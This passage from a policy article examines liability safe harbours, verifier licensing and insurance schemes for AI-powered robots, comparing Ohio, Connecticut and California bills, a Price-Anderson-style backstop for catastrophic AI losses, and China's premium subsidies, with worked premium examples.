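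Ohio's bill would do the most for defendants. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (2026) explains that an injured person could overcome the presumption only with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases. They would have to prove that the company had, for example, hidden a known risk from the verifier, and that this caused the injury. A scalded customer would struggle to find out what the company had hidden. In its fiscal note, the commission expects the bill to affect very few cases in the near term. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026) page lists three hearings, and the bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the legislature's two-year session ends this month.

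Ohio's bill would also require the attorney general to revoke a verifier's licence if a system it had approved caused a material harm of the kind the verifier was licensed to prevent, though the verifier might get a chance to fix the problem first. Even a very safe robot arm will eventually burn somebody if enough restaurants use it, so a careful verifier might avoid physical machines altogether. Connecticut more sensibly lets the state revoke approval only if the harm reveals a serious weakness in the verifier's methods.

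### Would a safe harbour make robots safer?

A safe harbour protects a firm from liability if it has met certain conditions. The California committee objected that immunity "disincentivizes careful planning" and leaves injured people to bear losses they didn't cause.

If a presumption like Ohio's cut the victim's chance of collecting from 50% to 10%, the liability insurer in the earlier example would expect to pay $2,000 a year instead of $10,000. Verification would therefore be worth $8,000 a year to the maker and its insurer. But a sensor that prevents a fifth of accidents would then save the insurer only $400 a year, down from $2,000.

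A strong safe harbour therefore gives companies a reason to seek verification, but much less reason to do anything the verifier doesn't ask for. The law probably prevents injuries if the verifier insists on changes that halve the number of burns, but if the verifier only reviews documents, there may be more burns than before, and fewer of the victims will get compensation.

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes these laws, argues that companies need a reason to volunteer and calls Connecticut's evidence rule a meaningful incentive. The incentive may be weaker than Fathom suggests, because judges might often have admitted a relevant safety test without the rule. Connecticut and California have avoided the worst risk of a safe harbour, but their laws may attract few companies.

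Fathom also has an interest in the outcome. It sponsored California's original bill and told the committee that it was one of a handful of organisations likely to qualify as a certifier, though it says it takes no money from corporations. CSIS recommends that governments license such verifiers, mainly so that insurers can find out what they are covering. CSIS isn't entirely neutral either, since Greg Allen of its Wadhwani AI Center testified for Ohio's bill at the same hearing as Fathom.

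Lawmakers could reward verification without taking compensation away from victims. They could protect a verified maker only from punitive damages, which insurance often can't cover anyway, and make that protection depend on carrying insurance. A 2002 US law on anti-terrorism technology does both and caps an approved seller's liability at the amount of insurance the government requires it to buy. The simplest reward would be a lower premium, which needs no change to liability law if insurers trust the verifier.

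### Public money for the largest losses

Governments sometimes take on losses that private insurers won't. The best-known American example, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, covers nuclear accidents in layers. The operator of a large reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance for its site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The industry's liability ends there, and Congress has promised to consider how to handle any further losses.

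The second layer gives each operator a financial reason to care about other operators' safety. The government originally promised up to $500 million on top of the $60 million that private insurers would offer, but it withdrew that commitment as the second layer grew to replace it.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered scheme like this for catastrophic AI losses that hit many policyholders at once, but to introduce it in stages. In an earlier article, Trout proposed making developers of the most advanced models strictly and exclusively liable for AI catastrophes, up to a cap, and requiring them to carry insurance. The government would reinsure or cover losses too large for any insurer. Trout thought a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less business rather than take more care.

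Robots don't need such a scheme yet. In the earlier example, a shared fault made 1% of robots each cause a $1 million injury. At that rate, 50,000 robots running the same model would cause $500 million in losses, the point where Trout expects cover to run out. Losses would reach the $16 billion that the nuclear scheme provides with 1.6 million robots. Humanoid shipments are still far below either number of robots, so lawmakers have some time, though perhaps not much.

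The nuclear scheme would also be hard to copy directly, because it relies on utilities being able to pay $166 million after an accident at somebody else's plant. A robot maker as short of cash as Miso couldn't keep a promise like that. Robot makers would have to pay into a fund in advance, or the large companies that supply their AI models would have to join the scheme.

A free government backstop can also encourage carelessness. A supplier that expects the state to pay for a fleet-wide accident has less reason to test an update on 100 robots before sending it to 100,000. The government could charge for the backstop based on how many robots run each model, and charge less to suppliers that release updates gradually.

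### Insurance as a way to sell more robots

China's government issued guidelines on the subject in March 2026 and treats insurance mainly as a way to speed up adoption. CSIS reports that it has announced measures to make AI insurance for businesses easier to get, cheaper and more effective, and regards this as industrial policy. Cheaper cover would help careful and careless restaurants equally to buy their first robot.

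The effect on safety depends on how the government makes insurance cheaper. From 2015, a Chinese programme reimbursed makers of newly developed heavy equipment for up to 80% of their insurance premiums. If a government reimbursed 80% of the premium for the warehouse with full cover, the sensor would still cut the total premium by about $12,000, but the operator would save only $2,400 and so wouldn't buy the $5,000 sensor. If the government instead spent the money on the sensor or on testing the robot, the robot would be safer and the operator's premium would still fall.
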